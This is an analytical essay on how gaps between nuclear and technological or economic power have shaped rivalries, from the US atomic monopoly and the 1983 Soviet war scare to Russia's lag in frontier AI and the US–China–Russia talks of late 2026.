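American leaders at first hoped the bomb would win concessions without an open threat. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, expected it to make the Soviets easier to deal with over Eastern Europe. At a conference in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and then refused to give way. A year later Stalin told a British journalist that atomic bombs frightened people with weak nerves but could not decide a war. He can't have fully believed this,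 since he had already made a Soviet bomb an urgent priority. The historian David Holloway argues that Stalin thought any sign of fear would invite more pressure. If so, the American lead made the Soviets less willing to compromise.

The Soviet army gave Stalin some protection in the meantime. By 1948 the Soviet Union had cut its forces from more than 11 million people to about 3 million, and many of the 175 divisions that Western intelligence counted were far below full strength. But the United States had demobilised even faster, and its war plans assumed its troops would have to leave continental Europe. An atomic attack on Soviet cities would probably have led to a Soviet occupation of Western Europe.

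The bombs could not have prevented this. In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 of them, none ready for immediate use, and only about 30 aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet government surrender or to slow the Soviet army's advance much.

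Some people wanted to use the monopoly anyway. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. Winston Churchill, then in opposition, wanted the West to force a settlement before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Truman's government never adopted either idea. NSC-68, an American policy paper of April 1950, gave some of the reasons: an attack probably would not bring surrender, Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia, and many Americans would find attacking first repugnant.

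American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged that the Soviet Union would most probably test its first bomb in mid-1953, but the test came in August 1949. This mistake may have helped keep the peace, because a government that expects a shift in five years has less reason to fight now. Still, the main obstacle seems to have been the toll a war would have taken. Soviet strength on land made American air power much less useful, although nobody can separate that effect from the moral and political objections to war.

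The Berlin blockade shows how little the United States could achieve with its atomic monopoly, or the Soviet Union with its stronger ground forces. In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to the western half of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Stalin wanted to stop the United States, Britain and France from creating a West German state. The American monopoly did not deter him, probably because a blockade was too small a provocation for an atomic attack. Truman rejected an armed convoy, which might have started a ground war, and supplied the city by air. Soviet forces could then stop the supplies only by shooting down unarmed aircraft.

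In July Truman sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but none of those he sent could carry one. It is hard to say whether they influenced Stalin, because Soviet forces had already let the airlift continue for about three weeks when the bombers arrived. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, the same month the West German state was founded.

The blockade fits the view that mismatched rivals avoid all-out war but still have dangerous confrontations. But the same two countries had worse crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962, when both had nuclear weapons, so confrontation did not require a mismatch.

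The end of the American nuclear monopoly did not make the world noticeably safer either. In 1949 Stalin turned down North Korean requests to invade South Korea, but in early 1950 he approved the invasion. By then the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, the communists had won the civil war in China, and American troops had left South Korea. Any of these changes could have made him bolder.

### Nuclear parity and a growing lag

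By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had more than 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons and was roughly level with the United States, but its economy was falling behind. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Soviet output was about 44 per cent of America's in 1975 and 41 per cent in 1983. The Soviet Union was further behind in computing. In the late 1960s its government decided to copy IBM's System/360, an American computer from 1964, and its factories produced the first copies only in the early 1970s.

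In the early 1980s, the United States was developing conventional weapons that combined airborne radar, computers and guided missiles to destroy tanks far behind the front. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, said in 1984 that such weapons were becoming nearly as effective as weapons of mass destruction. According to the American journalist Leslie Gelb, Ogarkov had complained privately a year earlier that American children played with computers while some offices in the Soviet Defence Ministry had none. He doubted that the Soviet Union could catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution.

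Ogarkov also pressed for the economy to prepare for war, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a formerly top-secret review by outside advisers to the American president. In a 1982 book he called for faster ways of moving the armed forces and industry to a war footing. By early 1983 he was urging a defence industry official to start preparing, and one of the Board's sources called him a "dangerous man".

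Yet in a September 1983 article, Ogarkov wrote that a country under attack would always have enough nuclear weapons left to do unacceptable damage. He may have meant this as a warning to Washington, but it also fits his view that the Soviet Union lagged more seriously in conventional arms. A military leader can therefore be very worried about falling behind in technology and still expect nuclear deterrence to hold.

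Other Soviet officials had more specific reasons to doubt the deterrent. The Board estimates that only 15 to 18 per cent of Soviet missile submarines were normally at sea or on their way to patrol areas, and a spy ring in the US Navy had told Moscow how well the Americans could track them. No bombers stood ready to take off at once. By contrast, about 95 per cent of the silo-based missiles could launch within minutes, but only if their crews received an order in time.

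By 1983, new radars and satellites had raised the Soviet Union's warning time for an attack by American land-based missiles from about 13 minutes to 30. Then the United States prepared to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners feared these would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. Their calculation assumed a range of 2,500 kilometres, but according to the Board the real range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases.

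### The computer model of Soviet strength

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, tried to measure the whole balance of power with a computer model. The model was part of an effort called RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. By the Board's account, the KGB developed it in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. KGB analysts assumed the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority, and the model was supposed to show when that point was near.

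The model had about 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly drawn from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The model rated Soviet strength as a single number on a scale where the United States always scored 100. The experts considered 60 safe, 70 a desirable margin, and 40 the point at which Soviet inferiority would become dangerous.

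By 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45, which is surprising for a country with about as many nuclear weapons as its rival. If, for example, nuclear forces counted for a quarter of the total and the Soviet Union scored 100 on them, its average score on everything else would have to be (45 − 25) ÷ 0.75, or about 27. Warheads may have had very little weight in the model, or Soviet forces may have scored low because so many were vulnerable. The reported score is also quite close to the ratio between the two economies.

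A single index of this kind can make an economic lag look like a military emergency. Slow growth could lower the score that was supposed to warn of an attack, even though it did not make Soviet missiles any less destructive. The weights also seem badly chosen for this purpose, since industrial output helped decide the Second World War over six years but would matter much less in a nuclear war that lasted a few hours.

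The Board thinks even an accurate assessment would have worried Soviet leaders. Later American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed to achieve their wartime objectives. That was still about 1,500 warheads, enough to destroy every large American city. The Soviet Union therefore had enough for deterrence, and looked weak only if it needed to fight and win a nuclear war.

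The model's influence is uncertain. The KGB reportedly sent its results to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and military leaders would tell the Politburo that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Board also repeats a claim that the Soviet Union would then attack within weeks, but censors have removed the source. The Board found no sign that the model was connected to military plans or that the Politburo had prepared to act on its results.

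The historian Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, doubts that RYAN was working at all in 1983. He uses archives from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and other former Soviet allies, which the Board did not have. They show that RYAN was still a research project, whose members were arguing about what to measure and did not settle on a final list of 292 warning signs until 1986. In October 1983 the head of KGB foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told East German officials that the project's central decisions had not been made. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, considered RYAN a waste of time.

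The two accounts may partly describe different things. RYAN included both the model of overall strength and a worldwide search for signs of an attack, so the KGB could have been producing monthly scores while the warning system was unfinished. Even then, it seems unlikely that Soviet leaders would have started a nuclear war because of a program their intelligence officers distrusted.

The search for warning signs distorted what Moscow heard. From February 1983, KGB officers in London had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing. Moscow wanted them to watch banks, slaughterhouses and post offices, and it wanted officers elsewhere to track sales of fine jewellery. The London officers did not believe an attack was coming, but they sent alarming material because headquarters had asked for it. Moscow praised one report about a local campaign for blood donors. A government can misread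 its rival this way even when most of the people collecting the information know better.

### How dangerous was Able Archer?

In the Able Archer 83 exercise, NATO practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. An earlier account dated it from 2 to 11 November 1983. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival*, disputes those dates using a US Air Force report. The Board dates the exercise from 7 to 11 November.

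NATO held the exercise every year, but the 1983 version used new message procedures, and before it began, NATO simulated moving its forces step by step from normal readiness to a general alert. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains secret government documents, lists other possible causes of alarm: 170 flights carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe in radio silence during a larger series of exercises that autumn, and participants mistakenly called B-52 bomber flights "strikes".

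The Board describes an unusual Soviet reaction:

- Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises.
- Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.
- Air units stopped nearly all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have more aircraft ready, and some kept aircraft at 30 minutes' notice around the clock.

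The Board concluded that Soviet leaders were genuinely worried, though it could not tell how much. It thought the situation could have become extremely dangerous if bad intelligence or an unlucky coincidence had made the exercise look real. American officers in Europe saw the Soviet activity and chose not to raise their own alert. The Board called this the right decision but said they made it by instinct, because nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might fear an attack.

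Miles argues that Able Archer did not come close to causing a war. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance, and a spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo did not discuss the exercise at its meetings on 15 and 24 November, although it had held an emergency meeting in September after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner. Several senior officials, including Mikhail Gorbachev, later said they had never known about the exercise. Miles also traces most of the near-war story to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer and British agent.

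Accounts differ on when the Soviet alert ended, and the date helps show whether Soviet commanders expected a real attack. Miles puts it on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, which would be a strange time to relax if they expected an attack. The Board reports that the air units did not resume normal flights until after 10 November.

A false alarm on 26 September also supports Miles. A new Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided at once that it was an error, and his superiors in Moscow accepted his judgment. Officers who expected an attack at any moment would probably have hesitated longer, although a single incident is as much evidence about Petrov as about the Soviet command.

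Miles has the better evidence on Able Archer itself, but that evidence has gaps. The KGB's archives remain closed, and retired officials have reasons to deny that they panicked. According to an official American documentary history posted by the National Security Archive (2021), it is unclear from the available evidence whether Soviet leaders really feared a first strike. In an earlier document collection, the Archive suggests that the Soviet alarm was both real fear and propaganda.

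Some of the fear is hard to explain as propaganda because Soviet forces acted on it in secret. Before 1980, missile submarines on duty had to be ready to launch within four hours. Sometime between 1982 and 1985, they became able to launch in 20 minutes, and navy officials complained that the new standards for boats in port would strain maintenance. In January 1983, the armed forces created a special alert condition for a surprise attack already in progress. One would expect such quick, defensive responses from a nuclear power that doubts its deterrent, and they would have made an accident more likely.

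Andropov, who ran the KGB until 1982 and then led the Soviet Union, seems to have feared coercion at least as much as war. In May 1981 he told a KGB conference that an American first strike was possible. Two months later, according to Miles, he told the head of East Germany's secret police that the Americans did not want to start a war. He thought they wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without fighting. Coercion may be the more realistic fear for a country that is losing a technological race.

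It is much less certain that the mismatch caused the alarm. Advisers had persuaded Andropov that his country would keep falling behind in economic power and science, so the lag probably contributed. But the American arms build-up, the Pershing missiles, the airliner and the poor health of Soviet leaders could have produced a frightening year without it. The lag also kept growing, yet relations were far better by 1989, when Soviet output was down to about 36 per cent of America's on Maddison's figures. If the KGB had kept its model running, the score would probably have fallen below 40 by then. Gorbachev responded to the same weakness with arms control and economic reform.

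### Economic powers without nuclear arms

Japan and West Germany had the opposite profile to the Soviet Union. By the 1970s they had the largest market economies after the United States, and both could have built nuclear weapons. West Germany promised in 1954 not to make them on its territory, but its leaders still explored a joint project with France and Italy in the late 1950s. The project ended when Charles de Gaulle took power in France. In 1967 Japan adopted a policy of not making nuclear weapons, possessing them or allowing them into the country. Both countries ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the mid-1970s.

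Neither country tried to turn its wealth into military equality with the superpowers, and neither fought a war over its lower rank. A mismatch can evidently last for decades without much danger. But both countries were allies of the United States, a leading nuclear power, and relied on its protection, so we can learn little from them about how a state behaves when the power it lags behind is its main rival.

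### What two famous cases can support

The two Cold War cases show, for example, that a declining monopolist can decide against preventive war and that an economic lag can feed fears about nuclear security, but they don't show how often either happens. They are also weak evidence that mismatches are safe. If every such mismatch had a 78 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, two in a row would still pass peacefully about 5 per cent of the time (0.22 × 0.22), so a standard statistical test would only just reject even a risk that high.

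How historians choose cases adds a bias in the other direction. Able Archer is famous because it seemed dangerous, while few people study the many quiet months in which the same two countries had the same mismatch. Famous stories can also be wrong. Torigian's review of Miles's article (*Article Review 1024*, 2021) begins with several Cold War anecdotes that are probably false, including the story that Nikita Khrushchev banged his shoe on a table at the United Nations.

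### Status inconsistency and war

Statistical studies avoid some of these problems by covering many states over long periods. Most test a version of status inconsistency, a gap between a state's rank on one measure and its rank or recognition on another. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung set out the idea in *A Structural Theory of Aggression* (1964), where he called it rank disequilibrium and applied it to people and groups as well as countries.

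Galtung reasoned that aggression is most likely from those who rank high on one dimension and low on another. Their low rank frustrates them, and their high rank gives them resources and a sense that they deserve better. He thought those who rank low on everything may be frustrated but lack the means to fight, while those who rank high on everything have little to gain. For aggression to follow, those with mixed ranks must also have tried other ways to rise, and their culture must have some practice in violence. *Inequality, Culture, and Violence*, a later assessment of his work, finds that such broad concepts are hard to test.

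In 1971 Michael Wallace made the first major test of whether gaps between states' capabilities and their diplomatic importance were linked to international wars. He measured importance by the diplomatic missions that other countries sent, and combined the gaps into one figure for the whole international system. Larger gaps tended to come before heavier wars, usually by ten to fifteen years. In 1974 James Lee Ray looked at individual European states instead and found little connection between a state's own gap and its involvement in war.

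Volgy and Mayhall (1995) argued in *Status inconsistency and international war* that the effect of status inconsistency on war depends on conditions in the international system. They divided the years from 1950 to 1987 into two periods and found that inconsistency was associated with more frequent wars in the earlier period and less frequent wars in the later one.

Jonathan Renshon's 2017 book gives the idea more support. Renshon measures status from the network of diplomatic ties, giving more weight to recognition by important states, and compares each state with its own group of peers. According to a summary by H-Diplo, a forum for historians and political scientists, states with less status than their capabilities would suggest are more likely to start military disputes and wars, and the likelihood rises with the size of the deficit. Renshon also finds that starting and winning conflicts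 raises a state's status, with gains still visible after five and ten years.

| Study | Sample | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1971 | International system, 1820–1964 | Total inconsistency and later war | More inconsistency, more war |
| Ray, 1974 | European states, 1816–1970 | Each state's inconsistency and its wars | Little connection |
| Volgy and Mayhall | International system, 1950–1987 | Inconsistency and frequency of wars | Positive at first, then negative |
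| Renshon, 2017 | States from the early 19th to the early 21st century | Each state's status deficit and the conflicts it starts | Larger deficit, more conflict |

The results conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Wallace could find more war in periods of high inconsistency even if most of the states fighting were not the inconsistent ones. Ray would then find little connection between a state's inconsistency and its involvement in war. Ray counted the states involved in wars, while Renshon counted those that started them. The results also depend on which peers a state is compared with, since a regional power may rank low in the world but have all the recognition it wants from its neighbours.

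Small samples are another reason. Wallace measured the system every five years, which gives only about 30 observations. Researchers who try several time lags and measures of war can also find a connection by luck. With nine independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 37 per cent (1 − 0.95⁹). Renshon's larger sample makes luck a less likely explanation, but status deficits could still be correlated with another cause of war, such as a recent rise in power.

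None of these studies tests mismatched polarity directly. Wallace and Renshon compare power with recognition, whereas a mismatch is a gap between two kinds of power. The Soviet Union in 1983, for example, was far behind in computing and output, but nearly everyone recognised it as a superpower, so it had little or no status deficit. Galtung's broader version covers a country like that, but it has the least evidence.

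Renshon's findings are more useful for predicting whom a dissatisfied state would fight. According to H-Diplo's summary, states seeking status try to exceed expectations, which leads them to choose weaker opponents. A nuclear power that resented its low rank in technology would therefore be more likely to attack a weaker neighbour than the country that had overtaken it.

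## Russia and other nuclear powers without frontier AI

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, so its lag in frontier AI can hardly have caused the war. But the war has since widened the gap between Russia's nuclear and AI power, because Western sanctions have cut the country off from the best AI chips. During the war, Russian leaders have issued frequent nuclear warnings, apparently to keep the United States and NATO out of the fighting.

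### Chips, models and electricity

After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the United States and its allies banned exports of advanced chips to Russia. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Russian-designed processors, stopped supplying them. Russia's own factories can make chips at about the 90-nanometre standard, which the leading manufacturers reached in the early 2000s.

Some foreign chips still reach Russia. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI models, inside a Russian V2U attack drone. Such a chip can help a drone recognise a target, but training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of much more powerful chips working together.

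The Russian government's targets for computing power are modest. The 2024 version of its national AI strategy aims to raise the combined power of the country's supercomputers from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to 1 exaflop by 2030. One exaflop, or a billion billion calculations per second, is roughly the power of 1,000 Nvidia H100s at the precision developers often use to train AI, or 15,000 at the higher precision common in scientific computing. Even 15,000 H100s would be less than 0.1 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Russian companies may own additional chips in ordinary data centres, but probably too few to raise the country's share by much.

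Russia has its own AI developers. The state-controlled bank Sberbank makes a family of models called GigaChat, and the internet company Yandex makes YandexGPT. Yandex said in 2025 that it had begun training one of its best models from the weights of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. This saves computing power and may keep Russian users within a year or so of the frontier, but it works only while Chinese companies keep publishing their models. In late 2024 Putin ordered his government and Sberbank to cooperate with China on AI, although China has too few advanced chips to spare many.

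Putin, by contrast, claimed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that Russia has a global advantage in AI, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT's *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026). He said the same day that Russia has the electricity AI needs and world-class reserves of oil, gas and coal, according to Москва 24's *Путин* (2026).

Russia has ample electricity for AI, but this helps it little because it is short of chips. It can generate more than 200 gigawatts, and one gigawatt can run roughly 700,000 H100s. While sanctions last, Russia cannot use its gas to obtain the chips it lacks.

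Cheap electricity would be more useful if foreign companies built data centres in Russia. Kirill Dmitriev, who runs Russia's sovereign wealth fund and negotiates with Washington for Putin, said in late November that the United States and China were interested in joint AI projects, according to Ведомости's *Дмитриев* (2026). Dmitriev has an obvious reason to talk up foreign interest. Such projects would also leave Russia dependent on its partners.

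### Nuclear plans after New START

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the main limits of New START for a year after it expired. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States rejected the offer once the treaty had lapsed, and that an American official called the treaty a "bad deal". Russia has indicated that it will stay within the limits for now and decide later about 2027. This is hard for outsiders to check because Russia stopped sharing data on its forces in 2023.

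Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent by putting more warheads on its existing missiles and bombers. The strategic warheads it has in storage, about 810, would be enough for an increase of 45 per cent (810 ÷ 1,796). Arming bombers would take hours or days, but loading the submarines could take months, and changing the land-based missiles could take years. The United States would probably notice a large build-up well before Russia finished it.

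In *Russia's Nuclear Deterrent and Its Weapons Procurement*, published in October 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, Sidharth Kaushal argues that limited money and industrial capacity will push Russia to focus on better offensive weapons rather than larger numbers of them. Kaushal expects more hypersonic gliders, and silo-based missiles that are more accurate and harder to stop or destroy. Russia would also put more emphasis on options for striking early in a war, and on lasers and electronic weapons that could interfere with an enemy's satellites and missile defences. Mobile launchers and submarines would matter less, and Russia would mainly hold them back for retaliation.

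This forecast is worrying because the locations of silos are known, so a force that relies more on them has more reason to launch on warning. Kaushal attributes the change to Russian doctrine, shortages and changing perceptions of threats, and does not single out AI. Russia could therefore adopt a posture that makes accidents more likely even if its leaders never think much about AI.

Russia's record on missile development is a reason to doubt that this will happen quickly. The Sarmat, the heavy missile Kaushal cites as an example, was due in 2018. Kristensen and colleagues know of only two successful flight tests, in April 2022 and May 2026. A failed test in September 2024 badly damaged the silo, and as of March 2026 Russia did not appear to have put any Sarmats on duty. By contrast, every division of mobile long-range missiles has already replaced its Soviet-era weapons. Mobile launchers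 will therefore remain a large part of Russia's force for years.

Russia's most direct way to counter AI-assisted searches for its missiles is to attack satellites. Kristensen and colleagues report that at least five mobile missile divisions have a laser called Peresvet, which may be able to blind spy satellites. American officials say that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit. A satellite with apparent links to this project was spinning out of control in April 2025.

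Lasers would be less useful against networks of thousands of small satellites. A nuclear explosion in space could disable many of them at once, but it would also damage Chinese and Russian satellites. Either kind of attack might convince Washington that a nuclear strike was about to follow.

According to RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, Russian planners thought before the war in Ukraine that they could use nuclear weapons in small "doses" during a regional war, then pause to see whether the enemy backed down. The study argues that a threat to their remaining weapons gives them a strong incentive to start with a larger attack, since they might lose those weapons during the pause. Better missile defences in Europe would add to the incentive, because a few missiles might not get through. The study does not treat the loss of Russia's second-strike capability as inevitable,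 since much depends on whether Europe builds the defences and long-range weapons it wants.

Russia's published nuclear policy could also lead to a misunderstanding over AI. The 2024 version allows nuclear use after enemy action against critical state or military infrastructure, if losing that infrastructure would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. The 2020 version had a similar clause. The wording could cover a cyberattack as well as a bomb. An American AI agent collecting information inside a Russian warning network might look much like one preparing to disable it. Kristensen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the new policy has changed military plans, and Putin may find the ambiguity useful.

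### What officials say about AI and what the armed forces do

Russian officials mostly complain about unfairness when they talk about foreign AI. In July 2026 Alexander Alimov, a deputy foreign minister, said it was alarming that two countries had 90 per cent of the world's AI capacity, according to RT's *Алимов назвал настораживающей концентрацию 90% ИИ-мощностей в двух странах* (2026). His figure matches MUFG's estimate for the United States and China combined. Later that month the foreign ministry objected that sanctions and imposed standards stop developing countries from building their own models, according to РИА Новости's *В МИД высказались о попытках помешать странам развиваться в области ИИ* (2026).

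None of these statements is about the survival of Russia's nuclear forces. If Russian leaders thought AI was about to make their missiles vulnerable, one might expect them to say so, since a warning could help deter an attack. But they might prefer not to reveal a weakness, and the Soviet navy did not announce that it had shortened its launch times in the early 1980s. Public statements are therefore only weak evidence that Russian leaders are not worried.

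Russia's armed forces seem to be using AI mainly for conventional war. RT reports that the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said Russia was introducing AI into its air defences and expected results by November 2026. Kristensen and colleagues trace the nuclear programme to other motives: parity with the United States, national prestige, weak conventional forces and a long-held fear of American missile defence. They do not list AI, though it could worsen both Russia's conventional weakness and its fear of missile defence.

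In 2017 Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Over the past year, however, he has offered to share Russian expertise and looked for partners. This behaviour fits a leader who wants a share of the technology and recognition as a technological power better than it fits one who expects AI to disarm him. A leader who firmly believed the 2017 claim would have a strong motive to sabotage American and Chinese projects, or at least to spend far more on Russian ones.

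### The other nuclear powers

Six more nuclear states cannot build frontier AI on the scale of the two leaders. Their positions differ because some are allied with an AI leader and others face one as an enemy.

| State | AI leader it can turn to | AI position against its main nuclear rival | Vulnerability of its nuclear force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | United States, an ally | Ahead of Russia with American help | Small, but one submarine is always at sea |
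| France | United States, an ally | Ahead of Russia with American help | Small, with submarines and aircraft |
| India | United States, a partner without a defence treaty | Behind China; probably ahead of Pakistan | Mostly on land, with a few submarines |
| Pakistan | China, its main arms supplier | Probably behind India | On land and close to its rival |
| Israel | United States, a close partner | No openly nuclear-armed rival in its region | Small, probably with some weapons at sea |
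| North Korea | None it can count on | Far behind the United States | Small, mostly on mobile land launchers |

Britain and France can buy access to American models, and France also has a developer, Mistral. Their more immediate worry is Russian missile defence. In RUSI's *Russia could intercept European nukes ‘within ten years,’ experts warn* (2026), Kaushal says that the credibility of both deterrents depends on their ability to strike Moscow, which will be tested harder as China stretches American forces. Kyiv Post's *Moscow’s Expanding Air Defenses May Undermine Europe’s Nuclear Arsenal* compares the problem to Iran's in 2024, when Israel and the United States reportedly shot down about 90 per cent of the missiles in two large Iranian attacks.

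Those Iranian missiles were slower than submarine-launched ones and carried conventional warheads, so the comparison probably exaggerates what Russia could do. The Spectator's *Will Russia really be able to stop Britain’s nukes?* (2026) points out that Russia has few strategic interceptors and keeps most of them around Moscow. The main system there has 68. If Russia fired two at each of the 40 warheads from one British submarine, it would run out after 34. Even if each pair had a 90 per cent chance of success, three or four of those 34 warheads would get through, along with the six that Russia could not engage, so about nine would reach the city. A much larger system could change this result, and better AI might help to direct it. Russia could therefore gain on Britain and France in this contest while falling behind the United States in another.

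India and Pakistan could each get AI from a different leading AI power. The balance between them could shift within months if Washington gave India much better tools for finding mobile launchers, or if Beijing gave Pakistan the same. Both countries also have very little warning time, because their missiles can reach each other's cities in minutes.

The Arms Control Association fears that weapons with AI-assisted targeting could strike nuclear-related sites and provoke retaliation. It says India launched such an attack during the 2025 war. Indian missiles hit Nur Khan air base, near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, but India's air force denied hitting a suspected nuclear site at Kirana Hills. It is not clear how much AI contributed to the strikes. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, although its government could have read the attack on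 Nur Khan as the start of a larger attack.

Israel is the safest of the six because it has American support, a strong AI industry and no neighbour with nuclear weapons. North Korea is in the most danger. It has defence treaties with China and Russia, but China may not want to share its best military AI, and Russia has little to share.

North Korea's position is worse because its force is small. Suppose an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each mobile launcher, and the outcomes were independent. It would have a 12 per cent chance of destroying all the launchers in a force of 20 (0.9²⁰), but less than a one-in-a-billion chance if there were 200. Russia could therefore tolerate a level of American skill at finding launchers that North Korea would have strong reason to fear.

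North Korea passed a law in 2022 that requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command. Nobody outside the country knows how the armed forces would carry this out. The law was mainly a reaction to American and South Korean plans to kill the country's leaders, but better surveillance software would make those plans look more realistic.

### Different talks for different domains

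In the autumn of 2026, the leading powers discussed AI, nuclear arms and trade in groups of different sizes.

| Subject | Main forum | Participants | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Agreement to discuss risks and warn of serious incidents |
| Nuclear risk | Shenzhen summit | United States, China and Russia | A declaration and a promise of further dialogue |
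| Trade | Board of Trade, APEC and the G20 | Two countries in the first, about 20 members in each of the others | A longer tariff truce and some purchases |

The AI talks began on 20 September, when Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

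Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear what would be serious enough for the channel, or how much each side would tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.)

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of them, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

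Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026: *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is broader than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, since a person can be "involved" in a decision without having much control over it. The dispute over chips remained unresolved (Ng, 2026: *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

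Putin joined them on the same day for the three countries' first summit. In their declaration, which appears in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), the leaders committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to increase fuel supplies, and objected to international courts that overstep their jurisdiction. They also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no date for the dialogue and promised no limits on weapons, and the declaration does not mention AI.

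The statement on nuclear war is welcome, but it is weak evidence of restraint. The same three countries issued an earlier version with Britain and France in January 2022, less than two months before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the new version positive but asked for action on disarmament. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it.

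China and Russia approach negotiations in opposite ways in the domain where each is weaker. China refuses to negotiate nuclear cuts with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, and a treaty could lock in that gap. Russia has very little AI to limit, and joining the AI talks would give it information, status and perhaps technology. A lagging state's attitude to negotiations seems to depend on whether it expects to catch up without them.

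The United States and China negotiated the most important trade terms directly, though they also used the meetings of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), whose 21 members include Russia, and planned to meet again at the G20 in Florida. In September they extended their tariff truce by two months and continued work on lowering tariffs for about $30 billion of goods on each side. Their new Board of Trade has only two members, so economic diplomacy between them looks more bipolar than the distribution of world output.

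### How Russia has reacted

Russian commentators noticed that the AI dialogue between the United States and China did not include their country. The historian Andrei Sidorov said on state media it was regrettable that only two countries were taking part, but he accepted that this was because they lead in AI. Казаков (2026) reports in *Историк отметил важность участия России в диалоге США и Китая* that Sidorov urged Russia's political parties to make AI a priority.

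Alimov was more critical, but he criticized Washington, not Beijing. In Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), he called the new American term a departure from human control over important decisions. He also linked it to a strategy of technological dominance that he said results in sanctions and a widening digital divide. Putin had welcomed a Chinese proposal to pool the world's efforts on AI and its risks, according to РИА Новости's *Путин* (2026). This preference makes sense because Russia has more influence in a large forum led by China than in talks between two leaders.

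After the Shenzhen summit the tone became friendlier. According to Парламентская газета's *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне* (2026), Putin said that the three leaders had discussed threats from AI, though their declaration does not mention them. Putin may value the standing he gained at the summit more than a seat at the AI talks. Jonathan Eyal of RUSI told Reuters that Putin had "gained credibility and escape from pariah status". Russia's economy is barely a tenth the size of China's, Reuters notes, but Putin appeared as an equal in Shenzhen because the subject was nuclear weapons.

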